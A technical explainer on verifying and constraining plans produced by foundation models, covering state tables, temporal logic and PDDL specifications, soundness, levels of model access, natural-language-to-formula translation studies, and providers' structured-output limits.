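# Making plans from foundation models meet goals and constraints without access to the model's internals

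## What a plan must satisfy, and how much of the model can be seen

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developer trains on broad data and that other people put to many uses, including planning. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model produces a list of actions for a robot, a software agent or a scheduling program to carry out. The list can read well and still fail. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that has to put dishes in a dishwasher. Its plan calls for PUTIN, the action of placing a held object in a container, while the dishwasher door is still closed.

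They call this a semantic failure. A misspelt action name or a missing argument would be a syntactic failure, which a program can find from the text alone. PUTIN with a plate and a dishwasher is a well-formed line, and only a program that tracks whether the door is open can detect the error. Such mistakes are common. Yidou-Weng and colleagues examined where 100 plans from ProgPrompt, an older prompting method, failed in a household simulator: 60 failed at GRAB, 21 at PUTIN and 10 at PUTBACK, because the hands were already full, the object was somewhere else or the container was shut.

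Several methods catch or prevent these failures without retraining the model or inspecting its weights. All need a precise statement of what the plan must satisfy, but they differ in how much access to the model they need.

### States, actions and a dead end

In a smaller version of the task, a robot with one hand faces a closed dishwasher, and a plate lies on the table. At the end, the plate must be inside the dishwasher and the door closed again.

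A *state* describes everything that matters for the task at one moment. Here it consists of where the plate is (on the table, in the hand or inside) and whether the door is open, so there are six possible states. An *action* moves the robot from one state to another. Its *precondition* must hold just before the action, and its *effect* holds just after.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
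| OPEN | door closed, hand empty | door open |
| GRAB | plate on table, hand empty | plate in hand |
| PUTIN | plate in hand, door open | plate inside, hand empty |
| CLOSE | door open, hand empty | door closed |

A *plan* is a finite sequence of such actions, or a program with branches ("if the door is closed, OPEN"). A *goal* is a condition that must hold when the plan ends. A *constraint* is a condition on every step or on the order of steps. Preconditions are constraints, and so is a rule like "never open the door during a wash". The *specification* is the goal and constraints written in a formal language that a program can check, and that program is the *verifier*.

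With four actions and six states, the whole task fits in a table.

| Plate | Door | Possible actions and where they lead | Fewest actions to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | closed (start) | OPEN → table, open; GRAB → hand, closed | 4 |
| table | open | GRAB → hand, open; CLOSE → table, closed | 3 |
| hand | open | PUTIN → inside, open | 2 |
| inside | open | CLOSE → inside, closed | 1 |
| inside | closed (goal) | OPEN → inside, open | 0 |
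| hand | closed | none | no route |

The last row is a trap. At the start the plate is on the table and the hand is empty, so GRAB is allowed. Once the robot holds the plate, it has no free hand for the door, and it can't put the plate into a closed dishwasher. A person would set the plate down again, but the list contains no action for that, so the robot is stuck. (Whether a state is a dead end always depends on the list of actions. Adding PUTDOWN would remove this one.)

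There are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four actions. Three of them satisfy every precondition: OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE; OPEN, CLOSE, OPEN, CLOSE; and OPEN, CLOSE, OPEN, GRAB. Only the first reaches the goal.

### Three notations for the same task

The Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, is the usual input language for planning programs. It describes a task through its actions, each with a precondition and an effect, much as in the first table:

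```
(:action PUTIN :precondition (and (in-hand) (open)) :effect (and (inside) (not (in-hand))))
```

Temporal logic describes the whole sequence instead of the single action. The version for finite sequences, LTLf, is the subject of a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ○ for "at the next instant". The precondition of PUTIN becomes

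$$\Box(\bigcirc \text{PUTIN} \rightarrow \text{in-hand} \wedge \text{open}),$$

which reads: whenever PUTIN is the next action, the plate is in the hand and the door is open now. The goal is ◇(Last ∧ inside ∧ ¬open), where Last is true only at the final instant. The word Last matters. Without it, a plan could load the plate, close the door, open it again and stop there, and the formula would still be true. LTLf also has a limit that De Giacomo and Vardi point out: it can require that the door be open whenever PUTIN happens, but it can't state that PUTIN is available whenever the door is open, because formulas describe the runs that happen and leave out the ones that could have happened.

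A finite automaton is the form that programs find easiest to use. It consists of five parts,

$$A = (\Sigma, Q, q_0, \delta, F),$$

an alphabet of symbols, a set of states, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. For the dishwasher, the symbols are the four actions, the states are the six rows of the table plus a seventh for "some precondition failed", and the one accepting state is "inside, closed". The verifier starts in the first row, follows one arrow per action and checks where it ends up. Automata and temporal logic connect directly: as *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) recalls, every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. The converse fails. An automaton can require a sequence to have even length, for instance, and no LTLf formula can.

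Size is a problem for automata. Adding a second plate increases the number of states in the dishwasher automaton from six to sixteen, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues note that this number grows exponentially with the detail of the scene.

### Soundness and completeness

Here, a planning system is the model plus any programs around it. The system is *sound* if every plan it releases meets the specification, and *complete* if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists.

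A system that never answers is sound, because it releases no invalid plans. A system that releases all 256 four-action sequences is certain to include the valid one, but its other 255 answers are wrong. Knowing that a system is sound is therefore of little use without also knowing how often it answers.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring in an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. It therefore scores higher by answering "unknown" every time than by getting fourteen answers right and one wrong. That makes sense for a tool whose only product is proofs, but a household robot that scored itself this way would leave chores undone.

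For planning, a measure that penalizes a system for giving no answer is more useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that a system completes correctly and without any violation, so a system that never answers scores zero. The survey also found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, captured the intended meaning of the rules, and left the agent as useful as before.

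Soundness also depends on what the system takes to be true. In *Meta-Ctrl*, the automaton starts from the state that the robot's perception reports, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues say that their guarantee holds for this believed state and for the encoded constraints. If the camera reports an open door when the door is closed, the plan GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE is valid for the believed state, but its first action puts the robot in the dead end in the actual kitchen.

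### What the beginning of a plan can settle

Suppose the plan arrives one action at a time. If the first action is PUTIN, the verifier can reject the plan immediately, because no later action can undo the violation. If the first action is OPEN, the goal isn't met yet, but that isn't grounds for rejection, because the plan may be unfinished.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction exact for concurrent programs. A property is a *safety* property if every violation of it happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterwards. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls the sequence up to such a point a bad prefix. No continuation of a bad prefix satisfies the property. A *liveness* property has no bad prefixes, so any beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Both definitions concern infinite executions, but Alpern and Schneider treat a program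 that stops as repeating its last state forever, so the idea also applies to finite plans.

Preconditions are safety properties, and the dishwasher goal, taken alone, is a liveness property. It may therefore seem enough for a program to check the preconditions at every step and the goal once at the end.

Starting with GRAB while the door is closed violates no precondition, and it conflicts with the goal only when the preconditions of later actions are taken into account. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the safety part in their proof is the smallest safety property that contains the whole requirement. For the dishwasher, this property forbids both PUTIN and GRAB while the door is closed. The list of preconditions is a weaker rule, so a step-by-step check of preconditions lets the robot pick up the plate and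 detects no problem until no legal action remains.

Avoiding this takes *lookahead*, which means estimating, before each choice, whether the rest of the plan can still meet the specification. In the dishwasher task, the last column of the state table gives the exact answer, even when the plan's length is limited. If the robot may take only four actions, OPEN followed by CLOSE is already a bad prefix, because two actions remain and the goal is four away. For larger tasks, filling in the whole column takes too much computation, and methods differ largely in what they use instead.

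### How a language model produces a plan

A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the user's software extracts the actions from the resulting text. The vocabulary of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. In *Meta-Ctrl*, a plan of seven or eight actions for a typical household task took about 43 tokens.

At each step the network computes one number, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

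$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software around the network then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again. In this process, called *autoregressive* generation, the model predicts each word from the words before it, usually from left to right (*Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, 2024). The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

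Suppose each action is one token, and at the start of the dishwasher task GRAB has logit 2, OPEN has logit 1, and every other token has negligible probability. GRAB then has a probability of 73% and OPEN 27%. These numbers measure how well each word continues the text, and a description of loading a dishwasher may well begin with the plate and leave out the door. The formula doesn't refer to the six states. Since ordinary generation never goes back to change a token, a robot that follows this text reaches the dead end about three times out of four.

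### Levels of access

To intervene in that process, the user has to reach it. The levels below run from the least visible to the most.

| Level | What the user can do | Use in the dishwasher task |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | send prompts and read finished text | run the complete plan through a verifier and ask again if it fails |
| Provider-side grammar | upload a format rule that the provider enforces during generation | exclude every line that isn't one of the four actions |
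| Token probabilities | read the probabilities of some likely next tokens, and sometimes raise or lower chosen ones | see that GRAB has 73% before accepting it |
| Full logits | read and change the score of every token at every step | forbid GRAB while the door is closed |
| Internal activations | read the numbers that the network's layers pass to one another | search for a trace of the door's position inside the network |

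The first level is *text-only access*. *Partial access* covers the next three, along with the ability to interrupt generation partway. Neither includes internal activations or retraining. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access differently, into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and its grey-box level includes some internal activations and fine-tuning as well as token probabilities. A method described as "grey-box" may therefore need more than partial access.

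The levels of access aren't strictly ordered, since a provider can enforce a grammar without showing token probabilities, or the reverse. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) separates *read* access, where the user sees token probabilities, from *write* access, where the user can add a bias to chosen tokens. Of the five commercial models in its experiments, three offered both (with probabilities for the top five tokens only) and two offered neither. Five tokens out of 128,000 can be too few, because if the only safe action ranks sixth, the user can't see that it was an option.

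Users with text-only access can recover some of what they are missing by repetition. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates the probability of a next token by sampling from the same context $m$ times and counting how often the token appears:

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{\text{number of samples in which } y \text{ comes next}}{m}.$$

This works well only for likely tokens. A token with a true probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 samples about 37% of the time. The user would also need a new batch of samples for every position in the plan. For most planning tasks, it takes less work to ask for whole plans and check them.

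### Why the verifier checks the plan and leaves the network alone

A more ambitious idea is to prove that a given model never produces a bad plan. Formal verification of neural networks aims to prove that the output has a stated property for every input in some set. In its 2024 funding call, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked how far anyone can assure that robots run by foundation models will behave only as directed. DARPA wrote in the call that existing verifiers had worked in narrow scenarios but "do not scale" to large foundation models.

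SAFRON offered exploratory grants of $100,000 to $300,000 for at most twelve months, and applications closed on 13 January 2025. DARPA also invited negative results, such as a proof that every robot of a certain kind has some short instruction that triggers a given bad behaviour. The programme has since helped fund *Meta-Ctrl*, which steers the model's output, and *SAFECAST* (2026), which detects failures of robot policies.

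The number of possible inputs is part of the difficulty. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with input length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. Verifiers that use the weights can treat whole regions of inputs at once, but large networks are hard for them to handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that for a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, so a verifier that always reaches an answer needs exponential time in the worst case. Faster verifiers compute rough bounds on the output. They never certify a false property, but they return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose, and they are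 still limited by memory.

The largest network in the 2025 contest benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list has 138 million parameters, while the small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion. The two vision transformers, the networks there most similar to a language model, have about 70,000 each because the benchmark's builders cut down the layers to make verification possible.

Some methods provide part of the proof. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) uses a foundation model to interpret images and instructions but leaves the final choice of action to a separate network with two layers of 32 units, which existing tools can verify. Someone has to train that network, so a user who can only use the model as supplied can't apply the method. *BEAVER* (2025) works directly on language models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It checks every output sequence whose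 probability exceeds a chosen tolerance and leaves the rest unresolved. A developer can use it to assess how risky an open-weight model is, but it doesn't correct bad plans.

Checking a single plan is far easier. To verify OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE, a program looks up four transitions in the state table, and the work is the same whether the model that wrote the plan has 70,000 parameters or a trillion. The proof covers only that plan from that starting state, so the program has to run again for any other plan or starting state.

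## Writing the goal and constraints in a form that can be checked

The value of a verifier's soundness depends on the accuracy of its specification. The dishwasher verifier compares each plan with a hand-written table of states and actions. If the table omitted the rule that OPEN needs an empty hand, the verifier would accept GRAB, OPEN, PUTIN, CLOSE, and the robot would get stuck after the first action. Later checks would not reveal the mistake because they rely on the same table. Dantas and colleagues call it false assurance when the program finds no violation but the plan is unsafe.

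A specification is too loose if it accepts a bad plan and too strict if it rejects good ones. People usually notice excessive strictness quickly because the system keeps rejecting plans that look fine. For example, the automaton in *Meta-Ctrl* rejected 17% of the reference plans. When a specification is too loose, its author may not find out until a bad plan runs.

### From a sentence to a formula

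Take the rule "never open the door during a wash". Its author first has to decide which facts the program will track. The six-state task has no wash cycle, so it needs a new fact, *washing*, and an action START that makes it true. Then there is the word "open", which could refer to the action OPEN or to the state of the door. The two readings give different formulas:

$$A:\ \Box(\bigcirc \text{OPEN} \rightarrow \neg\text{washing}) \qquad\qquad B:\ \Box\neg(\text{washing} \wedge \text{open})$$

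Under A, the machine must not be running when OPEN is the next action, while under B, it must never be running while the door is open.

The plan OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, START begins a wash with the door open, which spills water on the floor. It satisfies A, since no OPEN happens during the wash, but it violates B. B also has a gap, because many real dishwashers stop as soon as someone opens the door. If the description of OPEN includes that effect, *washing* becomes false at the same instant as *open* becomes true, so a plan that interrupts the cycle satisfies B. That plan violates A, so the household probably wants A ∧ B.

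A cautious author might write □¬OPEN instead. This keeps the door closed during every wash, but it also rejects the only four-action plan that loads the plate: OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE.

### A rule about two calls

Many rules for software agents concern how one action relates to an earlier one. In a benchmark of airline customer-service tasks, an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write this as a formula about the agent's calls to the airline's software:

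$$\forall c:\text{Cancel-Resv}.\ \exists c':\text{No-Flown}.\quad c' \prec c\ \wedge\ c'.x_{rid} = c.x_{rid}\ \wedge\ c'.r = \text{true}$$

Each call that cancels a reservation must come after a call to the flown-status tool with the same reservation number. That earlier call must have returned "true", which here means that the passenger hasn't flown yet.

A formula that omits any of these conditions still looks reasonable, but short test plans show how it differs from the complete formula. In the table, A and B are two reservations.

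| Plan | Correct verdict | A faulty rule that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| check A (true), cancel A | pass | "never cancel" |
| cancel A | fail | no rule at all |
| cancel A, check A (true) | fail | one that ignores the order |
| check B (true), cancel A | fail | one that ignores the reservation number |
| check A (false), cancel A | fail | one that ignores the result |
| check A (true), look up booking time, cancel A | pass | "check immediately before cancelling" |
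| answer a question about seats | pass | "check in every conversation" |

The last row is an easy mistake to make in temporal logic. The natural translation uses the operator U, "until":

$$(\neg\text{cancel})\ \mathrm{U}\ \text{checked}$$

This forbids cancelling until a successful check has happened, but U also requires the check to happen at some point. An agent that only answers a question about seats therefore violates the formula. Adding "∨ □¬cancel" fixes this. In this logic, *cancel* and *checked* are also plain true-or-false facts that can't include a reservation number. Each reservation would need its own pair of facts and its own formula, which is one reason to prefer the version with ∀ and ∃.

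Even that version doesn't limit how old the check can be, so it allows a cancellation today based on a check from last week, and the passenger may have flown in between.

He and colleagues give an example of a sensible-looking plan that breaks the rule. The plan looks up the reservation, computes the time since booking and cancels if that is at most 24 hours. This follows another of the airline's rules, but the plan never checks the flown status, so Soteria's verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tool.

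### Valid syntax, wrong meaning

Few users can write such formulas, so the obvious step is to have a language model translate the sentence. Like a plan, the translation can fail in syntax or in meaning. A formula is *syntactically valid* if a parser can read it, and *semantically correct* if it accepts exactly the plans that whoever wrote the sentence would accept. "Never cancel" is a syntactically valid translation of the airline rule.

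A parser can check in milliseconds whether a formula is syntactically valid, but testing whether it is correct is harder. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) compares the model's formula with a reference formula, which is a common method. The two are equivalent if exactly the same sequences satisfy both, and a program called Spot can check this. Because someone has to write the reference first, the method works for a benchmark but doesn't help a user with a new rule.

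Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations into PDDL were semantically correct, and conclude that specification is the field's bottleneck. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which pairs 145,918 PDDL problems with English descriptions in three standard domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The models received the file that defines the actions and had to write only the file listing the objects, the starting state and the goal.

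To compare a model's file with the reference, Zuo and colleagues turn both into graphs of objects and facts, then add facts that the goal implies but doesn't state. For example, if the goal fixes the place of every block, the robot's arm must be empty. The files are equivalent if some one-to-one matching of objects makes the graphs identical.

Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2, all from 2024. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The largest Gemma 2 model described the right problem in 34.2% of its files after being fine-tuned on part of the benchmark, so 24.8% was the relevant figure for a user who can't train the model.

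A significant portion of the errors behind that number came from the models adding object types ("b1 is a block") when the domain file they were given had none. Accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions. A file with stray types doesn't fit its domain, so it is still an error, but a short script could fix it. The number therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o misread three requests out of four.

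### Newer models

The best recent evidence on temporal logic comes from *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026). They had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. On a single try, GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. GPT 5-mini scored lowest, at 63%. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

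Syntax errors had become rare, with only two in the whole set. Other mistakes were far more common. The formula left out part of the requirement in 32 cases, used a badly defined fact in 29, and in 23 could be true even though the system had broken the rule.

The averages hide large differences between requirements. One of them allowed a manual override except under two conditions, which the models called *e* and *h*. Across all models and tries, only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote

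$$\Box((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \bigcirc p),$$

where *a* means that the automatic mode is active and *p* that the system permits an override. This looks right. But when *e* holds, the left side is false, and an implication with a false left side is true whatever the right side is. So the formula accepts a system that permits the override under *e*, the very thing that the requirement excludes. It lacks a clause like □((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Another short requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while others could only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners and omitted the other half.

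Repeating the request is of limited help. Only two of the six models translated the override rule correctly at least once in five tries, and someone still had to recognise the right formula among the wrong ones. Policies with more rules are also more likely to contain an error. If each formula independently has an 83% chance of being right, all the formulas in a ten-rule policy will be right about 16% of the time.

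In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had a model write both PDDL files, including the actions, and revise them using a parser, a planning program and comments from a second model. They then ran the plan in a simulator that the system had never seen. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, the plan worked for 95 of 106 problems, or 89.6%. Two earlier translation methods, which they adapted to the same test and model, reached at most 45.3%. With other models, PDDLCoder solved fewer problems: 65 with Gemma 4 31b and none with Llama 4 Scout.

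The 24.8% and 89.6% figures are not directly comparable, because Laule and colleagues test whether one plan works and do not claim that the files mean the same as the reference. A file that lacks a constraint can still yield a good plan if the planner's solution happens to satisfy that constraint.

Forcing the output into a valid format doesn't ensure that it has the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines grammar rules with retrieved examples to help small models write temporal logic. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, its full version raised the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8% and the share of correct ones from 7.1% to 38.5%. The gap is wider in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where 93.7% of formulas were valid but 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 14.7% on the same test after seeing five examples.

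### What one extra sentence does

Planning benchmarks mostly use textbook problems that may have appeared in models' training data. Real users add their own conditions. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding a single sentence to a planning problem. They paired each of 100 block-stacking problems and 100 problems about finding a coin in a house with a constraint that annotators wrote in English and in code.

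They sort the constraints into four categories. In their example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to reverse the stack.

| Category | Added sentence (shortened) | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | All three blocks are on the table. | Two actions are enough instead of four |
| Goal | All three blocks should end up on the table. | The robot only has to take the red block down |
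| Action | After moving red, move yellow immediately. | Two extra actions for the yellow block |
| State | No stack may ever exceed one block. | No valid plan exists |

"Constraint" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere in this text because the initial category changes the starting state and the goal category changes the goal. The other two categories are constraints in the narrower sense.

Each model either wrote the plan directly or translated the task into a formal language, from which a solver produced the plan. In both cases a validator then ran the plan against the annotators' version of the problem. Translation came in several variants. The model could write everything at once, or first write the problem without the extra sentence and then edit the files to include it. It could also get up to three chances to fix errors that the software reported. These are the percentages of correct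 plans on the block problems, without and with the added sentence:

| Method | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 |
| PDDL, all at once | 97 → 60 | 69 → 40 |
| PDDL, then an edit | 97 → 74 | 75 → 42 |
| PDDL, then an edit, with error correction | 97 → 76 | 75 → 56 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score in direct planning by 39 points. Translating with an edit and error correction recovered 17 of those points. With the constraint added, that method beat direct planning for five of the seven models on the block problems, but sometimes by only two or three points, which is too small a difference to mean much with 100 problems. On the coin problems, it beat direct planning for none of the models. So the experiment doesn't show that translation is generally more accurate. Its advantage was clearest when Huang and colleagues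 replaced all the names in the block problems with nonsense words. On those problems, with the constraint, Gemini-3-Flash got 25% by direct planning and 55% by translating and editing.

The files for "do not stack block1 on top of block2" suggest why constraints are hard to translate. The correct files must declare a new relation, *do-not-stack*, add a precondition to the stacking action, and list the pair (block1, block2) in the starting state. If a model omits the precondition or the pair, the files still parse and the solver still returns a plan, but the constraint has no effect.

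Using a language designed to express constraints didn't help much. PDDL3, an extension of PDDL, has its own syntax for constraints, and the models made more syntax errors in it. Huang and colleagues tried temporal logic only on some of the coin problems, and Gemini-3-Flash's score fell from 97% to 36%. An example in their prompt translates "must visit the bathroom before visiting the bedroom" as (¬bedroom) U bathroom. That formula requires the robot to visit the bathroom even if it never visits the bedroom, which may or may not be what the sentence means.

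### Reviewing the formulas

No method here proves that a translation is faithful, because the original exists only in someone's head or in a policy document. But several kinds of review catch different errors, and they work well together.

In the most thorough approach, a model drafts the formulas and a person checks them. He et al. generate formulas from the airline's policy and the documentation of its tools, then inspect each one by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause, check that every enforceable rule about changing data has at least one formula, and write any that are missing. Reading only the formulas would miss omissions, the most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's study. Checking both ways takes considerable work, but the same formulas can then be used for every task in that domain. A rule like "be courteous" remains outside the system, because a record of tool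 calls cannot show whether the agent followed it.

In *back-translation*, a separate model or a person who hasn't seen the original sentence translates the formula into English, and the user compares the translation with the original. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its own formula, which they found helpful for difficult cases. But such an explanation is weaker evidence, because it may describe the intended meaning rather than the formula's actual meaning. The override formula literally means "in automatic mode, if neither condition holds, the system permits an override next". Comparing this with the original shows that the formula doesn't cover the case where a condition does hold. Newcomb and Ochoa advise checking every implication by hand and recommend a program that draws formulas as timelines for people who don't read logic.

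*Independent translation* has two models translate the same request separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) applies it to farm robots. One model writes the robot's mission and the other writes a temporal formula. At first the models compare only the number of tasks, because the researchers found that sharing more biased the result. The software tool Spot then generates example sequences that satisfy the formula, and a person or a model from a different provider decides whether they match the request. A program then checks the mission against the formula.

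Their example request is to drive to the northernmost tree and take the temperature, then take a CO₂ reading if it is below 30 °C and a thermal picture if it isn't. With shorter names, the formula is

$$\text{move} \wedge \bigcirc(\text{temp} \wedge \bigcirc((t{<}30 \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{CO}_2) \vee (t{\geq}30 \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{picture}))).$$

The formula is too strict because each ○ means the very next step, so a mission that pauses between driving and measuring fails. It is also too loose because it allows extra actions at the end, so at 25 °C a robot that takes the CO₂ reading and then an unnecessary picture passes. The method uses a fragment of temporal logic without "always", so it cannot express standing prohibitions such as the one about the dishwasher door. Both writers are also versions of Claude and may share a misreading.

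If both translations are formulas, Spot can compare them directly. When they differ, a program can produce a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. For example, only one of the two dishwasher formulas accepts the sequence OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, START. A person who can't read either formula can still say whether a wash should start with the door open.

*Test plans* check the formula without a second translation. Whoever writes the formula also writes a few plans that must pass and a few that must fail, like the seven for the airline, and checks them against the formula whenever anyone edits it. The plans that must pass are easy to forget, but without them the rule "never cancel" would get a perfect score by rejecting every plan that must fail.

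Another way to test a specification is to have a solver produce a plan from it and compare that plan with the original request. In PDDLCoder, a second model makes this comparison, and Laule and colleagues withhold the PDDL files from it so that it judges only the plan. In one puzzle about moving rings between pegs, the generated files often allowed the robot to take a ring from underneath another, and the second model could identify this error from the plan. Without its comments, success on that puzzle fell from 93% to 40%, and the total number of problems solved fell from 95 to 73. A single plan reveals a missing constraint only if the plan violates it. If the solver finds no plan for a task known to be possible, the specification is probably too strict.

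### Hard rules and preferences

Some requirements shouldn't be written as strict formulas. When a manager draws up a rota, the rule that nobody works two shifts at once is a *hard constraint*, which every acceptable plan must satisfy. Giving people two consecutive days off is a *soft constraint*, which a plan may break, although breaking it makes the plan worse. The manager would rather drop this requirement than have no rota.

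*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool built around this distinction. Earlier work had found that purely hard constraints were too rigid for users. Numerical weights confused them because they couldn't tell what a given number would do. In U-Define, people write each constraint in plain language and mark it as hard or soft. The system translates hard constraints into formal logic and verifies them by model checking, an exhaustive search through everything the plan could do. A language model judges the soft ones. The user sees which constraints the plan meets, and can then revise the constraints or switch them between hard and soft.

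In studies with general users and with experts, Lee and colleagues found that the two types of constraint improved perceived usefulness, performance and satisfaction without making the tool harder to use. These findings are mostly based on users' own impressions. The formal guarantee covers only the hard constraints, and because a language model translates them, all the errors described above can still occur.

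The label can also be wrong. A small shop may have no valid rota if the manager marks the days off as hard. If the rule about double shifts is marked as soft, a language model makes the decision and may accept a rota that includes one.

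## Finding out what access the model gives and how often its plans fail

Once the specification is written, the choice of enforcement method depends on which controls the model's interface offers and on *p*, the share of the model's plans that meet the specification when nothing checks or corrects them. A method that steers individual tokens is useless if the interface doesn't expose them, and a user who gets 99% valid plans needs a different system from one who gets 30%. Both the controls and *p* can change with every new model version, and the controls sometimes change between versions.

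### Format rules that the provider enforces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users of their models upload a JSON schema. JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields and lists, and a schema states which fields must appear and what they may contain. For the dishwasher, it could be:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"plan": {"type": "array", "items":
     {"type": "string", "enum": ["OPEN", "GRAB", "PUTIN", "CLOSE"]}}},
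 "required": ["plan"], "additionalProperties": false}
```

The provider compiles the output schema into a grammar and, as the model writes, blocks any token that would break the grammar. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support different parts of the schema language, and each lists the parts it supports in a document titled *Structured outputs*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
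| Recursive schemas | yes | no | yes |
| Smallest and largest value of a number | yes | no | yes |
| Smallest and largest length of a list | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | yes |
| Regular expressions for a text field | yes | simple ones | not listed |
| Complete grammars | yes, for custom tools | not listed | not listed |

A recursive schema refers to itself, so it can describe a plan whose branches contain further branches. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for recursive schemas. With Anthropic's models, the user has to write out each level of branching separately and stop at some depth. A missing numeric bound is easier to replace. An example in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* limits the number of passengers on a flight by listing the integers from 1 to 10 as the only allowed values. For a quantity like a robot's speed, the user would have to list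 the permitted speeds or check the number afterwards.

Providers also limit how large and complex schemas can be. At Anthropic, one request may include at most 20 strict tools (tools whose inputs must match their schema), 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. Anthropic also stops compiling the grammar after 180 seconds, and each optional parameter roughly doubles part of that grammar. A robot with 30 actions therefore can't have a strict tool for each action, but a single tool with a field that lists the 30 action names stays within these limits. OpenAI's limits are looser, at 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values. Google gives no numbers but warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

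For rules that don't fit a schema, OpenAI accepts regular expressions and grammars written in Lark, a notation for describing languages. These constrain the input to a *custom tool*, which takes plain text instead of JSON. OpenAI doesn't support some Lark features and may reject a grammar that is too complex, so it advises users to keep grammars simple and put limits on repetition.

Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers have the most options. According to vLLM's *Structured Outputs*, vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, can restrict the output to a fixed list of answers or make it match a regular expression, a JSON schema or a context-free grammar. Users' own software can also read and change the model's logits.

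The access you get to a model depends on the service you use to reach it as well as on its maker. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, Anthropic offers structured outputs only through an older integration that covers models up to Opus 4.6.

### When the format guarantee doesn't hold

All of these guarantees have exceptions, and a planning program has to handle them.

If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, its refusal may not follow the schema. Both OpenAI and Anthropic mark refusals so that a program can detect them. Anthropic says a schema field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Planning prompts can easily cause this problem because they often ask the model to think through each step.

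An answer that reaches the token limit breaks off in the middle. This is harmless if the program waits for the complete plan. But if the program executes actions as they arrive, a plan cut off after OPEN and GRAB leaves the robot holding a plate in front of an open dishwasher.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve the capitalisation of fixed values in a schema. If the schema allows "Plate rack", the model may return "Plate Rack" without an error message. A verifier that compares names exactly would then reject the plan or, worse, treat the two spellings as different objects. Anthropic recommends ignoring case in comparisons and avoiding names that differ only in case.

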